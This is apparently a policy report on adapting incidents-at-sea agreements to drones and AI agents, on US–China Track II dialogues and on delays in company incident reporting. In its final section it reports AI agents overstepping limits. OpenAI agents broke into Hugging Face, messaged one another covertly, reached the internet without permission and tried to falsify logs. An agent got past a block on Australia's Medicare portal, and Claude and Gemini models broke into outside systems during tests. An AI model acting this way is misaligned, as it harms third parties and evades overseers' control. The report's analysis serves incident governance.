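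Horowitz and Scharre proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement" with written rules for how autonomous military systems behave, especially at sea and in the air. Governments would share information about planned deployments in disputed areas, and their militaries would consult each other when questions arose, possibly over a hotline for incidents in progress. The agreement could be less formal than the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement and would not have to be legally binding.

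Nobody can inspect the software inside a rival's drone, but Horowitz and Scharre argued that nobody needs to if the rules concern outward behaviour. For example, other crews can see whether a crewless boat obeys a rule against firing first. They found an older parallel in prize law, which regulated how warships and privateers treated other ships in wartime. Those captains were also beyond the reach of their governments once at sea, and the rules covered matters such as which ships they could attack and how ships had to identify themselves.

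The best rules, in their view, are those that a country would hurt itself by breaking. An army that refuses to take prisoners, for example, gives its enemy a reason to fight to the death. A country could also announce a rule on its own, such as having its autonomous ships return fire but never shoot first. If every country adopted that policy, the result could be stable without a treaty.

One of the two related measures the paper lists is to mark autonomous systems with paint, lights, flags or radio broadcasts, so that other crews know how autonomously they are operating. This is difficult because a drone may switch between modes during one flight, and operators have sometimes misunderstood the automation of their own systems, causing accidents. Horowitz and Scharre warned that a signal the other side trusts but misreads could be at least as dangerous as no signal.

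The other measure is to keep autonomous systems out of agreed areas, such as demilitarised zones or the flight paths of airliners. The two countries most need such a rule in places whose ownership they dispute, but a government may fear that staying away will weaken its claim.

Rules can also break down when a new weapon works better without them. Submarines in the First World War could not follow prize law without surfacing and exposing themselves to attack. The rules did not adapt, which led to unrestricted submarine warfare. A drone swarm that is effective only if it strikes first would similarly make it hard to keep a promise not to fire first.

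The 1972 negotiators chose not to specify how far apart ships must stay, which makes the agreement harder to adapt to crewless boats. A programmer cannot simply tell a boat to stay "well clear", so someone has to translate that phrase into distances, or into a model that behaves as if it had them. The two militaries would then have to reopen the question the negotiators avoided and agree on distances, or discover at sea that their boats use different ones.

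Horowitz and Scharre presented all this as preliminary ideas for further study. Founders Pledge, which advises charitable donors, then gave CNAS $100,000 to explore whether an agreement was feasible. According to Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks*, a workshop under the grant brought together people from AI companies, governments and militaries. One participant believed that the group had spent more hours that day on confidence-building measures for crewless systems than anyone had before. Such measures help rivals better judge each other's intentions.

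Five years after the original proposal, Horowitz (2026) describes a more modest version in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*. His Autonomous Incidents Agreement would be a forum for sharing information about the deployment of military systems that use machine learning. He suggests building it on the existing US–China dialogue on maritime incidents. Information sharing would come before any rules of conduct.

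He also argues against waiting, because people often expect too much of a new technology, and users who trust a machine too much are less likely to catch its errors. If so, accidents should be most likely in the years before militaries have learned from them. An article in Lawfare argues for agreeing on rules as well, because governments find it easier to lie about military AI when there are no rules that others can cite to name and shame them.

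### From drones to software agents

In a hypothetical encounter, a crewless American patrol boat meets a Chinese frigate. The boat shows a light to signal that nobody is on board, and Washington has already told Beijing that it will be in the area that week. When the boat swerves towards the frigate, the frigate's crew film it, and a naval attaché receives a short report the same day. All of these steps except the light have counterparts in the routine under the 1972 agreement, and the light only adds another signal.

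The steps are much harder to apply to the payment failure described at the start, because the banks' engineers cannot see the agents that sent the requests as the frigate's crew can see the boat. They also have no equivalent of a warship's flag to show which government is responsible. An internet address shows at best where a server is, and a Singaporean firm may be running a Chinese model on a rented American machine. Each of the three governments could then say, with some justification, that the agent belongs to somebody else.

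It is also harder to hold anyone in command responsible for what an AI agent does. A navy can discipline a captain who breaks the rules, but an agent's user may only have asked it to get an invoice paid, and neither the user nor the developer chose the behaviour that did the damage. Agents can also be more numerous than ships. Nearly 150 warships made the Mediterranean dangerously crowded in 1973, while nearly 700 agents took part in the break-in at Hugging Face alone. Finally, most agents belong to companies, which the 1972 agreement would not have bound.

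The table tests the main provisions against both kinds of system.

| Provision | Drones and crewless ships | Software agents |
|---|---|---|
| Keep well clear | Carries over if the parties agree on distances | Fails, because network traffic has no safe distance |
| No simulated attacks | Carries over, since others can see the behaviour | Mostly fails |
| Signals and markings | Carry over as lights or radio broadcasts | Help with honest operators only |
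| Advance notice | Carries over for deployments in disputed areas | Works for large planned tests, not for everyday use |
| Off-limits areas, as proposed in 2021 | Work where both sides accept the boundary | Work in part, as a list of protected services |
| Exchange of facts afterwards | Carries over | Carries over, with records from companies |
| Regular review | Carries over | Carries over, but once a year is too seldom |

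The ban on simulated attacks does not carry over to AI, which is a serious loss. At sea, a simulated attack visibly stops after the gun turns and before it fires. On a computer network, a security test, a theft and an act of sabotage may all begin with the same search for a weak login page. During a safety exercise, AI agents carried out a real break-in at Hugging Face.

Two governments could still promise not to send their own AI agents against each other's hospitals or payment systems. A 1989 US–Soviet agreement on dangerous military activities, which the two militaries modelled on the naval one, is a partial precedent. According to the U.S. Navy's instruction, one of the four activities it covers is hazardous interference with the other side's command and control networks. The agreement applies only to armed forces, so a similar rule would cover a military agent that disrupted a command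 network but not an airline's booking agent that caused the same disruption.

Horowitz and Scharre doubted that states would widely follow rules of the road in cyberspace, because the United States, China and Russia do not clearly share an interest in how states should behave there. All three spy on foreign networks and intend to continue.

One useful signal might be a label on an agent that names its operator and gives an emergency contact. This would save engineers hours if an honest firm had caused the incident through carelessness. The label should not count as proof of innocence, because an attacker could copy it or leave it out. Advance notice is also of limited use. A laboratory could announce a large test of hacking skills a few days ahead, but no government could announce every routine office agent.

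The exchange of facts after an incident adapts best to AI because it does not require anyone to recognise the agent during the incident. It may be more valuable for software than for ships. When two ships nearly collide, both crews can watch most of the encounter. In an emergent agent outage, the bank sees a flood of repeated requests, but firms abroad hold the records that show why the agents kept repeating them. Neither country can see the loop until someone combines the two sets of records.

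Those records are weaker evidence than a film of two ships, since the agents in the Hugging Face case tried to falsify logs. Investigators would want copies from more than one source, such as the victim, the company that rents out the servers and the model's developer. They would also need a version of the navy's rule that a factual exchange is not a protest, because a company's lawyers will resist handing over anything that could be read as an admission of fault.

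The review meetings would need different people and a faster schedule. Naval staffs who knew how ships behave drew up the 1972 agreement. Treasury and trade officials lead the US–China dialogue on AI, and they would have to bring engineers. If the meetings were yearly, participants would spend much of their time on models that users had already replaced.

### Whether such an agreement would suit China

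The United States and China have already tried to manage incidents at sea, with disappointing results. In January 1998 they signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, which set up regular consultation on maritime safety. According to another U.S. Naval Institute article, the American delegation kept "incidents at sea" out of the agreement's title because the phrase had Cold War connotations.

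On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 reconnaissance plane about seventy miles off Hainan. The Chinese pilot was lost at sea, and China held the American crew for eleven days after their emergency landing. The two militaries discussed the collision that September at a special meeting in Guam under the 1998 agreement. Eurasia Review's *Time For A US-China Incidents At Sea Agreement* describes the 1998 agreement as little more than an agreement "to talk about talking".

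In 2014 the United States and China went beyond their 1998 agreement and signed a memorandum with rules of behaviour for encounters at sea and in the air. They added rules for encounters between military aircraft in 2015. China also joined a non-binding code of signals for Pacific navies in 2014. An official quoted in Naval Technology's *Pacific navies agree to adopt CUES to prevent conflicts* warned at the time that "if you're intent on causing trouble, you're going to cause trouble, no matter what". Horowitz and Scharre acknowledged that air and naval incidents continued after both the 1998 and the 2014 agreements.

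Pedrozo, a retired navy lawyer who was a Pentagon adviser during the 1998 negotiations, argued in 2012 that a US–China version of the Incidents at Sea Agreement would be a mistake. His main reason was that the American and Soviet navies both wanted to sail freely across the world's oceans, while China objects to foreign military surveillance in its exclusive economic zone, the waters up to 200 nautical miles from its coast. Chinese crews that block an American survey vessel want it to leave, so there is no misunderstanding for the two navies to clear up. Holmes (2014) similarly asked whether Beijing would give up its maritime claims just to avoid trivial incidents.

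A naval agreement would also not cover most of the ships involved. Pedrozo writes that most of the harassment between 2005 and 2009 came from Chinese civilian agencies. In March 2009, two cargo ships tried to snag the USNS Impeccable's towed cable and then stopped in front of it, while a Chinese navy ship at the scene took no direct part.

He added that talks would let China demand stand-off distances that would push American surveillance away from its coast, that a bilateral agreement would raise the standing of a weaker navy, and that China breaks its promises. He also saw no need for new rules, because general rules for preventing collisions already existed. After the 2015 air rules, Kraska and Pedrozo (2016) extended this argument in *The US-China Arrangement for Air-to-Air Encounters Weakens International Law*. In the version published by CIMSEC, a maritime security group, they complained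 that an agreement without a real meeting of minds adds more ambiguity and confusion.

Some of these objections are weaker now. Pedrozo counted no Chinese aircraft carriers in 2012, but China now has three, so an agreement would hardly inflate its navy's importance. His point about existing rules supports an AI agreement. Pedrozo explains that the 1972 agreement was useful partly because the modern collision rules did not enter into force until 1977. AI agents have no equivalent rules, so governments are closer to their position in 1972 than in 2012.

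Continued incidents also do not prove that the agreements failed. Soviet and American crews still had about 40 incidents a year under their agreement, which people remember as a success. The record with China is more mixed than a list of collisions suggests. Pedrozo himself reports that after 2001 Chinese air force pilots intercepted American planes much more professionally and that confrontations between the two navies became much rarer. He does not credit the 1998 agreement for this, and China may simply have shifted the confrontations to civilian ships.

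The argument about deliberate pressure still applies strongly to drones in the South China Sea. If China wants an American surveillance drone gone, a shared code of signals will not change its mind, and having to program distances into crewless vessels would give it the opening Pedrozo feared. Some Chinese officers are nevertheless interested. Horowitz and Scharre cite Senior Colonel Zhou Bo, who in 2020 called for US–China confidence-building measures, including on military AI, and used the 1972 agreement as an example. The memorandum between the two militaries planned in September 2026 would be a natural place to try a few such rules.

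The argument is much weaker for an emergent agent outage. Neither government claims a right to let its companies' agents bring down the other's payment system, so the two can compare records without first settling a legal dispute. Espionage is the exception, because a government whose spying tool causes an outage will be no more willing to explain it than the navies are to discuss what their survey ships are looking for.

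Pedrozo's objection about civilian ships is the hardest to answer, because an AI agreement would have to deal mainly with private systems from the start. An agreement that bound only the armed forces would leave out nearly every agent in the payment failure, and a government that wanted to cause trouble could do it through a contractor. Pedrozo mentions a rule in the law of the sea that could help. It requires a country to ensure that ships flying its flag, including private cargo ships, operate with due regard for the safety of others. An AI agreement could similarly make each government responsible for finding out and reporting the facts about agents that run from its territory, whoever owns them.

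## Preparing terms in unofficial US–China dialogues

An agreement on AI incidents would need shared definitions, reporting forms and people who have practised using them. American and Chinese experts outside government have worked on parts of this since 2019 in talks known as Track II dialogues. Track I talks are between governments, and Track 1.5 talks include officials acting in a private capacity. Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, counts 12 Track II dialogues on the subject between China and the West, according to *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* by the former US diplomat Jay Kimmel.

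### What unofficial talks can do

Unofficial dialogues let the two sides test terms without committing their governments. If an American negotiator proposes that each side answer an incident query within an hour, Beijing may treat the proposal as an offer and ask for something in return. A retired official can suggest the same deadline informally and learn from the Chinese participants, for example, that nobody in Beijing could find out anything that fast. R. David Edelman, a former US official who takes part in such talks, says in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that governments keep "total deniability" and can take up the ideas or walk away. He adds that officials have no time for 100-hour dialogues and 50-page studies.

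Unofficial talks can also continue when official ones stop. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing held the 12th round of their dialogue during the gap in official AI talks that followed the 2024 Geneva meeting, and they had reached the 14th by June 2026. But Xiao Qian, who helps run the Tsinghua side, said in 2025 that each new set of sanctions made the talks harder to hold.

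### Brookings and Tsinghua

The Brookings dialogue grew out of a session on AI at a Tsinghua forum in July 2019. Brookings approached a former Chinese vice foreign minister about bilateral talks, and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) co-hosted the first round that October. According to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* (2024), the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation paid for the meetings, which took place in neutral countries. Colin Kahl, an under secretary of defense in the Biden administration, has recently led the American delegation.

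In Brookings' public webinar *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025), participants in the dialogue said they published nothing for the first few years and left time for dinners and side conversations. Before the early rounds, each side sent the other memos on topics such as the ways AI systems fail. Chris Meserole, one of the founders, thought these memos were among the most useful documents of the dialogue. They showed each delegation that the other understood the technology's dangers, which matters because a military that believes its rival doesn't understand them has a reason to rush its own systems into service.

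The memos also exposed differences in vocabulary, so the two teams set up a working group on terms. Each side produced its own glossary, though press reports sometimes describe the result as a shared one. The Americans published theirs on 30 August 2024, and CISS published *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024) as the Chinese companion. At the 12th round, in Munich in February 2025, the teams proposed 20 terms about AI risk and each defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). Dong Ting, a Tsinghua member of the group, said at the webinar that the point was to understand "why we define things differently", China Daily reported.

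A drafter can already take some wording from Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), which its American authors have since extended. It defines *unintentional escalation* as a rise in military activity that crosses a line one of the parties considers significant, when the state responsible did not intend or foresee this. That would cover the cabinet that puts its cyber forces on alert during a payment failure and alarms its neighbour. Other entries fit an AI incident channel less well:

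- *Loss of control* means that humans cannot direct or oversee an AI system. In an emergent agent outage, each firm may be perfectly able to switch off its own agent, so on this definition nobody has lost control of anything.
- An *out of control AI-powered military crisis* has to involve a military asset, which leaves out the agents of banks and airlines.
- *Incident*, the word on which the September 2026 agreement depends, has no entry at all.

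The dialogue also used scenarios. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution, who designed many of them, began with short hypothetical cases because they drew participants away from their prepared talking points. Her cases included the accidental use of an AI-enabled conventional weapon, AI-enabled disinformation, and AI in nuclear use. She wrote them so that nobody could tell which country had made the mistake. When the delegations met in person, she put them in mixed teams, which had to work out how an AI error in a conventional war might escalate.

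The two sides also took turns writing the scenarios, and Schneider found that the differences in their choices showed what each side feared most. Lu Chuanying, a Chinese cybersecurity scholar who played in the games, recalled that nobody wanted events to get out of control and that almost everyone kept stressing the need for a human in the loop. Players in a seminar room have little reason to want anything else, so his recollection is better evidence of their shared worries than of how commanders would behave. Most of the cases Schneider described involved weapons, and none involved civilian software that fails across a border.

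### A military series on accidents

The exercise most relevant to incident notices comes from a different series of dialogues. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) describes the series but does not name its organisers. The American participants include Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center. AI came onto the agenda around 2018, and by about 2020 the participants were working on definitions and a voluntary code of conduct for autonomous weapons. They met in Thailand in May 2024, around the time of the official talks in Geneva.

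In one role-play, an algorithm malfunctions and a weapon belonging to "Green-Land" hits an aircraft from "Blue-Land", killing the pilot. Participants were asked whether Green-Land could convince Blue-Land that the strike was unintended, and they quickly concluded that it could not. In a tense relationship, nobody would believe the explanation unless the country had already done a great deal of work on safety standards and transparency. A former senior US official who took part called this a big eye-opener for the Chinese side, which had preferred to discuss broad principles.

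The group then turned to what should happen after an accident. Neither country would let the other investigate its military, so the participants drafted standards for how each should investigate itself. The standards were meant to give each side reason to trust that the other would find the cause and keep the weapon out of service until the problem was fixed. The Americans hoped to finalise them in Thailand.

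An AI incident agreement could adopt this idea almost unchanged. A government that receives a first notice of an incident will soon want to know whether the model involved is still running.

### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together scientists from several countries rather than two national delegations. Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin founded the group. It has met five times, in Oxford in 2023, Beijing and Venice in 2024, Shanghai in 2025 and London in 2026, according to a report by Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research. Most of the group's published proposals are about preventing disasters. The Oxford statement, IDAIS (2023), proposed mandatory registration of advanced models, outside audits and immediate shutdown procedures for unsafe systems.

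The Venice meeting came closest to addressing incident notification. Participants included Geoffrey Hinton and the Tsinghua governance scholar Xue Lan, according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). The meeting's statement, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), proposed that each state first give a domestic authority the power to detect and respond to AI incidents. These authorities would then agree on incident reporting, tripwires, and a global contingency plan for severe cases. An international body would bring these authorities together.

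The sequence makes sense because a government with no domestic authority for AI incidents has little to report and nobody to report it. The Venice statement also warns that interactions among many AI systems may create emergent risks that are hard to predict. An emergent agent outage would be one example. The statement recommends monitoring systems after release and keeping central databases of incidents. These would help investigators afterwards, but the statement doesn't propose a hotline or explain how one rival would warn another during the first hours of an incident.

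The statement from the London meeting, held from 17 to 19 April 2026, warned that groups with limited technical skill could acquire some state-level methods of cyberattack within a year, and it called on countries to defend themselves together. If that forecast is right, it will become harder to tell a government's operation from an accident or a crime, and governments will more often ask each other whether they are responsible for an incident.

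### Proposals around the September 2026 summit

The 2026 proposals are more practical, and several deal directly with a channel for incidents. In April, three American researchers spent six days in Shanghai and Beijing to discuss AI loss of control. *Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, 2026) describes how Steven Kelly of the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) presented a method of "indications and warning", which intelligence agencies use to detect early signs of a crisis. If two governments shared even part of a list of such signs, one could call the other before an incident caused harm, such as the loss of a hospital's records.

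IST returned to the theme on 25 September, the day before the two governments published their summit texts. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy argue in the full title of *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that Washington and Beijing "need a habit of talking". In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a standing dialogue with regular meetings and a narrow scope, informed by the military maritime talks that the two countries began in 1998. Those talks are a modest model because they did not stop dangerous encounters, but they do show that officials can keep meeting when both sides see some use in it.

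On the Chinese side, Xiao called in June 2026 for stronger communication channels on major AI incidents. In her essay for Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, she warned that governments may increasingly read system failures as hostile intent. On 3 September, three weeks before the summit, her *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) listed what such communication should cover: major safety incidents, unexpected behaviour by advanced models, significant AI-enabled cyber events, large AI failures in critical infrastructure, and newly found vulnerabilities.

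Xiao thought it more practical to begin with designated emergency contact points in the relevant agencies than with a grand hotline, and to let them develop into something more formal. She also mildly criticised her own government for not publishing an agenda for the official dialogue, which left Americans to propose most of the topics.

China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reported on a discussion Brookings held on 6 October, after the summit. Kyle Chan of Brookings proposed "selective sharing", in which the two governments would start with limited information about incidents of concern, some of it already public, rather than try to negotiate detailed disclosure rules at once. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment wanted the November round to produce a structured, continuing dialogue and a way to communicate about fast-moving incidents that may cross borders.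 James Lewis, who has negotiated with China, thought arms control was the wrong framework because the two sides perceive the risks differently and lack the necessary data, and he preferred standards, principles and guidelines.

Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a commentary account belonging to Chinese state television, called for considerably more that same autumn in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. Drawing on conversations with a core Track II participant and people involved in the Chinese negotiations, it argued that the two sides must first agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. They would then have to settle which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what should follow if a government fails to report.

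Chan's approach would be quicker to start, and it would let each side learn what the other does with a notice before promising to send more. But a government that is free to choose what it shares will probably leave out its most embarrassing failures. The Chinese list describes a duty to notify, with penalties. The American participants in Thailand said that the Chinese offered principles while the Americans pressed for detail, and the list reverses those roles. Commentary in state media does not commit Beijing to anything, but an American drafter could reasonably ask the Chinese side to answer these questions.

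### How much reached the official texts

Participants claim influence over three official results: the 2023 decision to start AI talks, the 2024 nuclear statement in Lima and, more loosely, the general direction of official dialogue since then. An anonymous participant in the Thailand series told DefenseScoop that AI "probably" would not have been on the list for the 2023 summit without Track II, because officials first had to become comfortable with the subject. This is plausible, and the American team did meet Pentagon officials before flying to Thailand, but the evidence for both the contact and its effect comes from participants.

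Kahl similarly connected the dialogue to the Lima statement. He said the two delegations had agreed on several points, including that humans should keep control of nuclear launch decisions, and that Biden and Xi then "endorsed this principle". Brookings lists the point among the dialogue's contributions. The timing is consistent with his account, but the principle was already in the Western declaration of 2022. According to *China and America must get serious about AI risk*, a commentary carried by Mint, the governments also had to negotiate between themselves for more than a year to agree on that one sentence, partly because Russia had opposed similar language elsewhere. The dialogue probably did not supply the wording, though it may well have shown Chinese experts that the idea was harmless.

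The evidence that unofficial dialogue helped prepare the Geneva talks is weaker. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) say in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* that the Brookings dialogue helped lay the groundwork for them. Ryan Hass, who directs Brookings' China center and belongs to the dialogue, called the official talks "shambolic" and diplomatically unprepared. The two sides arrived with different expectations of the agenda even though their experts had been meeting for more than four years, so the officials made little use of any groundwork the experts had laid.

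The published record shows only that the idea behind the 2026 channel was already in circulation. Xiao had asked for incident channels in June and again in early September, and the Venice statement had proposed incident reporting two years earlier. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) reports that US officials proposed the notification mechanism when Bessent met He Lifeng in New York. The unofficial dialogues may have directly influenced that proposal, but the link is not obvious, because the Treasury led the talks and many of the American Track II participants come from defence and foreign policy.

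The official wording also gives reason to doubt that negotiators used the glossaries. The American glossary defines *meaningful human control* as requiring that operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons, that they know enough to judge whether an action is lawful, and that the weapon and its operators are properly tested and trained. When Bessent described the Shenzhen understanding in November 2026, he said that humans should be "involved". The two governments also used different names for the technology itself in September. Negotiators using the glossaries could have avoided the vague wording and the mismatched names, or at least recognized them.

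### Objections to Track II

People who volunteer for unofficial talks may overestimate what governments will accept. Kimmel asked veterans of official US–China dialogues and participants in unofficial (Track II) talks on AI safety to rate twelve possible topics. Both groups thought cooperation was valuable. The veterans thought official talks were more likely than not to be productive on only two topics, nuclear risk and the use of new models to fix flaws in open-source software. The Track II group was more optimistic about nearly every topic. The veterans may be too pessimistic after years of failed meetings on other subjects, but a drafter should still show any Track II text to someone who has negotiated with Beijing before relying on it.

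Critics also complain that the same few people attend, and there is some evidence for this. Yao signed each of the first three IDAIS statements, according to *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, and Karson Elmgren helped write two of the American proposals described above. Participants reply that the dialogues are meant to build familiarity. Meserole said that relationships formed in person sustained the talks when they moved online during the pandemic. Xiao said the Chinese project could draw on nearly 30 experts, even if they did not attend every round.

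The absence of operational staff is more serious. Even within one country, engineers who can read a failing agent's logs rarely meet officials who can authorise a message to a rival. Xiao calls this an "expertise-authority gap", since companies and universities have the knowledge while governments have the power to act. She wants regular channels between the two, and Kimmel suggests that governments invite public comments from laboratories and researchers before official talks. Neither proposal gives Track II participants authority during an incident.

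Another complaint is that Chinese participants stay close to the state. USIP's *How to Break the Impasse in U.S.-China Crisis Communication* says that the Chinese system does not reward speculative problem-solving outside the prevailing political line, which can affect even Track II. The former US official in the Thailand talks assumed that someone at every meeting was collecting information on the Americans. He did not mind, because a report through Chinese intelligence would get the American message to Beijing faster. For an incident agreement, closeness to the state is partly an advantage, since a form that pleases only independent scholars is of no use. But silence from the Chinese side may then reflect instructions rather than a lack of ideas.

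None of this work guarantees that anyone will answer a call. During the balloon crisis of 2023, the US defense secretary tried to reach his Chinese counterpart on an emergency line, and the Chinese military did not connect him. By then, unofficial groups had spent years running crisis simulations with Chinese civilians and officers, according to the Quincy Institute's *How to Break the Impasse in U.S.-China Crisis Communication* (2023). Edelman answers that Track II contributes ideas and does not pretend to be the government. This is a fair defence of the talks, but governments still decide whether to answer a call.

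### What a drafter should hand over

The glossary is the easiest task to pass to Track II, and "incident" should be its next entry. Agreeing on a single definition could take far too long. Xiao noted that the five recognised nuclear powers needed ten years for their joint glossary of nuclear terms. The teams could instead classify a dozen short cases, such as a stolen model, a false intelligence report or an overloaded payment system, and mark those both sides would call incidents. Officials could then start from those cases. The same exercise should cover "serious" and "unintended".

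A joint tabletop exercise could test the payment failure. The organisers would give one mixed team the bank's logs of repeated requests, and another team the records of the foreign firms whose agents sent them. Each team would fill in a draft notice in English or Chinese, and the other would act on the translation. A real duty officer probably could not fill in the boxes that both teams leave blank. If a team reads "we are investigating requests from your territory" as an accusation, the organisers can rewrite the sentence without diplomatic consequences. Engineers from AI companies and cloud providers should also take part, because former diplomats would otherwise guess at what the logs would contain.

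Only the governments can decide whether a notice is compulsory, whether a question requires a reply, and what happens if a government stays silent. They must also choose the offices that send and receive messages, and give someone there the authority to admit a failure at any hour. A Track II group can draft a clause stating that a notice is not an admission of legal fault, but it cannot stop a ministry or a court from treating it as one, or order a company to hand over its logs.

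## Getting the facts from AI companies to governments

A government that is asked "Is this yours?" will usually have to ask a company before it can answer. Somebody at the company has to notice that something is wrong, trace it to the company's own system and tell an official. The government then has to decide whom else to tell. In the best-documented incident of 2026, news that an OpenAI agent had got into an Australian government website took 92 days to reach the prime minister's office.

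### How OpenAI traced an attack to its own agents

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July. According to the technical report OpenAI published afterwards, the first warning signs appeared in the spring. Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged agents in a test of hacking skills, and the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. In early July, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal software service. They rebuilt the service, and the tests resumed on 7 July, before the leaders responsible for incident response understood that the agents were communicating with one another.

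Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. On 16 July it announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems and that it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, though it did not know who was responsible (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

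On 19 July, activity inside OpenAI's own network set off another alarm. Nobody connected it with Hugging Face until the following day, when OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials, and that its own investigation had turned up an OpenAI address. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July.

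OpenAI and Hugging Face each held half of the evidence, and they worked out whose agent it was within a day of comparing it. If Hugging Face had been a Chinese company, Beijing could have known from 16 July that an unknown AI agent had attacked a Chinese firm, and for the next four days OpenAI could not have told Washington whose agent it was. The comparison might also have taken much longer, because a Chinese victim would probably hesitate to discuss its stolen credentials with an American AI company.

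Independent confirmation came 44 days after the attack ended, when *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt 2026) was published on 26 August. For the investigation, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent two staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to work at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. OpenAI had limited the scope to 7 to 13 July, according to a summary under the same title (Greenblatt 2026), so the investigation did not cover the warning signs of May and June. A government that waited for this outside opinion before warning a rival would have acted far too late.

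### The Australian Medicare portal

The Australian case was less serious and took much longer. OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research public medical spending. When a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, blocked access to some of the information, the agent found a way in and opened non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

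Emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament in November allow a fairly exact chronology, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets out in Australian time:

- The agent entered the portal early on 19 June, which was still 18 June in the United States.
- OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, up to 54 days later, after searching through records of billions of agent runs.
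- OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September, another 29 days later.
- The agency's security staff first saw the email about 36 hours after it arrived, because OpenAI had sent it to a mailbox for tip-offs from the public.
- They confirmed the weakness on 15 September, told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's digital intelligence agency, and took the portal offline.
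- The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and the AI Safety Institute learned of the breach on 19 September.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the case public on 24 September, Australian time. He complained that "it took until September 10 before there was any notification at all" (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026).

For the first 54 days, the longest part of the delay, OpenAI did not know about the incident. A reporting deadline that starts at discovery would not have shortened that period. It could have shortened the next 29 days, which OpenAI attributed to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. That would be a fair reason to delay a public statement, but it is a poor reason to delay privately warning the owner of a website that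 other agents could still enter.

OpenAI has since adopted this view. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney that "it is better to inform even with partial information". Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* also reports that he agreed the breach might never have been discovered without the company's email. The victim's own monitoring therefore cannot replace a report from the developer.

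Canberra caused the last nine days of delay. The agency rated the incident "low" in impact, which was reasonable for a portal that held no personal records, so the case went through the usual route of technical staff and a regular meeting with the minister's advisers. But a rating based on the data at risk is a bad guide to whether a foreign AI system's behaviour could cause a diplomatic problem. The AI Safety Institute heard about the case only after a ministerial adviser asked whether anyone had involved it and remarked that people would want to know when it was told.

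Australia and the United States are close allies, so a company in one could write directly to a government agency in the other. A Chinese developer that emailed an American agency to admit that its AI agent had been inside the agency's network would be taking a far greater risk, and would probably want Beijing's permission first. The 2026 channel is meant for such cases, but reports sent through it must pass through at least two more offices.

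### Other incidents with incomplete dates

Most of the other known cases are missing the useful dates. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations during security tests, and Anadolu Agency reported that the tests went back to April. The Standard's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory safety rules after rogue agent incidents*, a Reuters story, adds a fourth Anthropic case. It also reports that OpenAI's agents took over a German website in the spring and used it as a message board, and that company officials had known about this for weeks without making it public.

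The evidence for the date of Google's incident is weaker. *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, a secondhand report on the Ukrainian news site bzh.life, says that a Gemini model got into three companies' systems during a test in May. Meta also had an incident, which *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) counts among those that did not trigger California's reporting law. In the table below, a dash means these accounts give no date.

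| Incident | Event | Company learns of its role | A government learns | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | By 16 July, from Hugging Face | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July |
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | 18 June (US date) | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September |
| OpenAI, German website | Spring | Weeks before publication | – | Early September |
| Anthropic, three organisations | From April | – | – | 30 July |
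| Anthropic, fourth case | – | – | – | 9 September |
| Google, three companies | May | – | – | By late September |

The column on governments is nearly empty. Companies may have told officials privately in some of these cases, and the technical chronology in OpenAI's report would not necessarily mention it. But companies have published when they told the public much more readily than when they told a government, and an incident channel depends on when governments are told.

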